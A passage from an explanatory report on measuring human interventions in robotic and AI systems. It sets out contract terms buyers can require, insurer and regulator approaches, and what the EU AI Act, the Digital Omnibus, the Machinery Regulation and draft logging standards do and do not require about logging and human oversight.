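Nieves advises buyers to ask about a supplier's full installed base, "including the sites where things did not go smoothly", and about uptime across a whole peak season. This is good advice, because suppliers otherwise tend to present their best site. But the measures he tells buyers to insist on are uptime, cycle times, mean time between failures, mean time to repair, and how consistently the process copes with varied inputs. The robotic cell could do well on all of these despite its 30 stops per shift. Nieves also values data on what robots couldn't handle, so the intervention rate would be a natural addition to his list.

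A buyer can put the following terms in the contract:

| Term | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as an intervention, including help from the supplier's engineers and contractors |
| Raw counts | Monthly figures for every site that uses the same model, by cause and consequence class |
| Exposure | Running hours and completed jobs for the same sites and months |
| Staffing | The number, role and location of people on duty, including time spent waiting |
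| Changes | Advance notice of new software and of changes to when the machine asks for help |
| Audit rights | Access to the original logs and lists of remote sessions, and permission to place an observer on site |

Suppliers may fairly object that a customer's warped cartons cause many of the stops. Recording the cause of each stop addresses this. Suppliers that need to protect other customers may number the sites instead of naming them. The definition of an intervention matters most, as Presto's "non-intervention" rate showed.

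An insurer is more interested in the damage and injury classes, and in what happens when many machines fail together, than in routine resets. It can base the premium on a stated number of attendants and require notice if the company employs fewer. A regulator can impose one definition of an intervention on a whole industry, which would address May Mobility's complaint that companies' figures are not comparable. The regulator can also collect raw counts in confidence and publish only rates.

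### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and some AI that performs a safety function in a product. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, including after its sale. The article lists minimum contents for the records only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

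*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, override its output, and intervene or stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must keep the logs under the organisation's control for at least six months.

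None of these articles requires anyone to count interventions, calculate a rate or publish either, so a company could comply fully without knowing how often people intervene in its systems. An emergency stop would probably belong in the log because it may indicate a risk. A routine reset might not, and a log that the system generates automatically is unlikely to include an inspector who refits parts in another room.

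The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

A system already on the market before those dates is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without new obligations. A company that scales up by copying an existing machine could therefore remain exempt from these rules for years.

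Factory robots fall under different rules because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the requirements for high-risk AI will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027. The Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lists the articles this legislation must reflect. The list includes the articles on logging and human oversight but omits Article 26, which contains the factory's own duty to keep logs for six months.

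Much of the robotic cell's software may fall outside even these requirements. The European Union now defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes AI meant solely for automation or efficiency. A camera system that detects people inside the fence would be covered, but a program that only decides how to grip a housing probably would not be, unless its failure could endanger someone.

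Technical standards may make it easier to count interventions from logs. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI logging, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), has a clause on entries triggered by human oversight, which an accompanying summary describes as manual interventions and audits. A related European draft includes events that help users monitor a system, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. In June 2026, Adam Leon Smith noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final.

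*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes recording when control passes between them, when a person checks the work and when someone repairs a misunderstanding. These records would capture many interventions in office software, but regulators don't have to adopt this interpretation of the law. Until a law or standard requires a count of interventions, a buyer who wants one has to require it in the contract.
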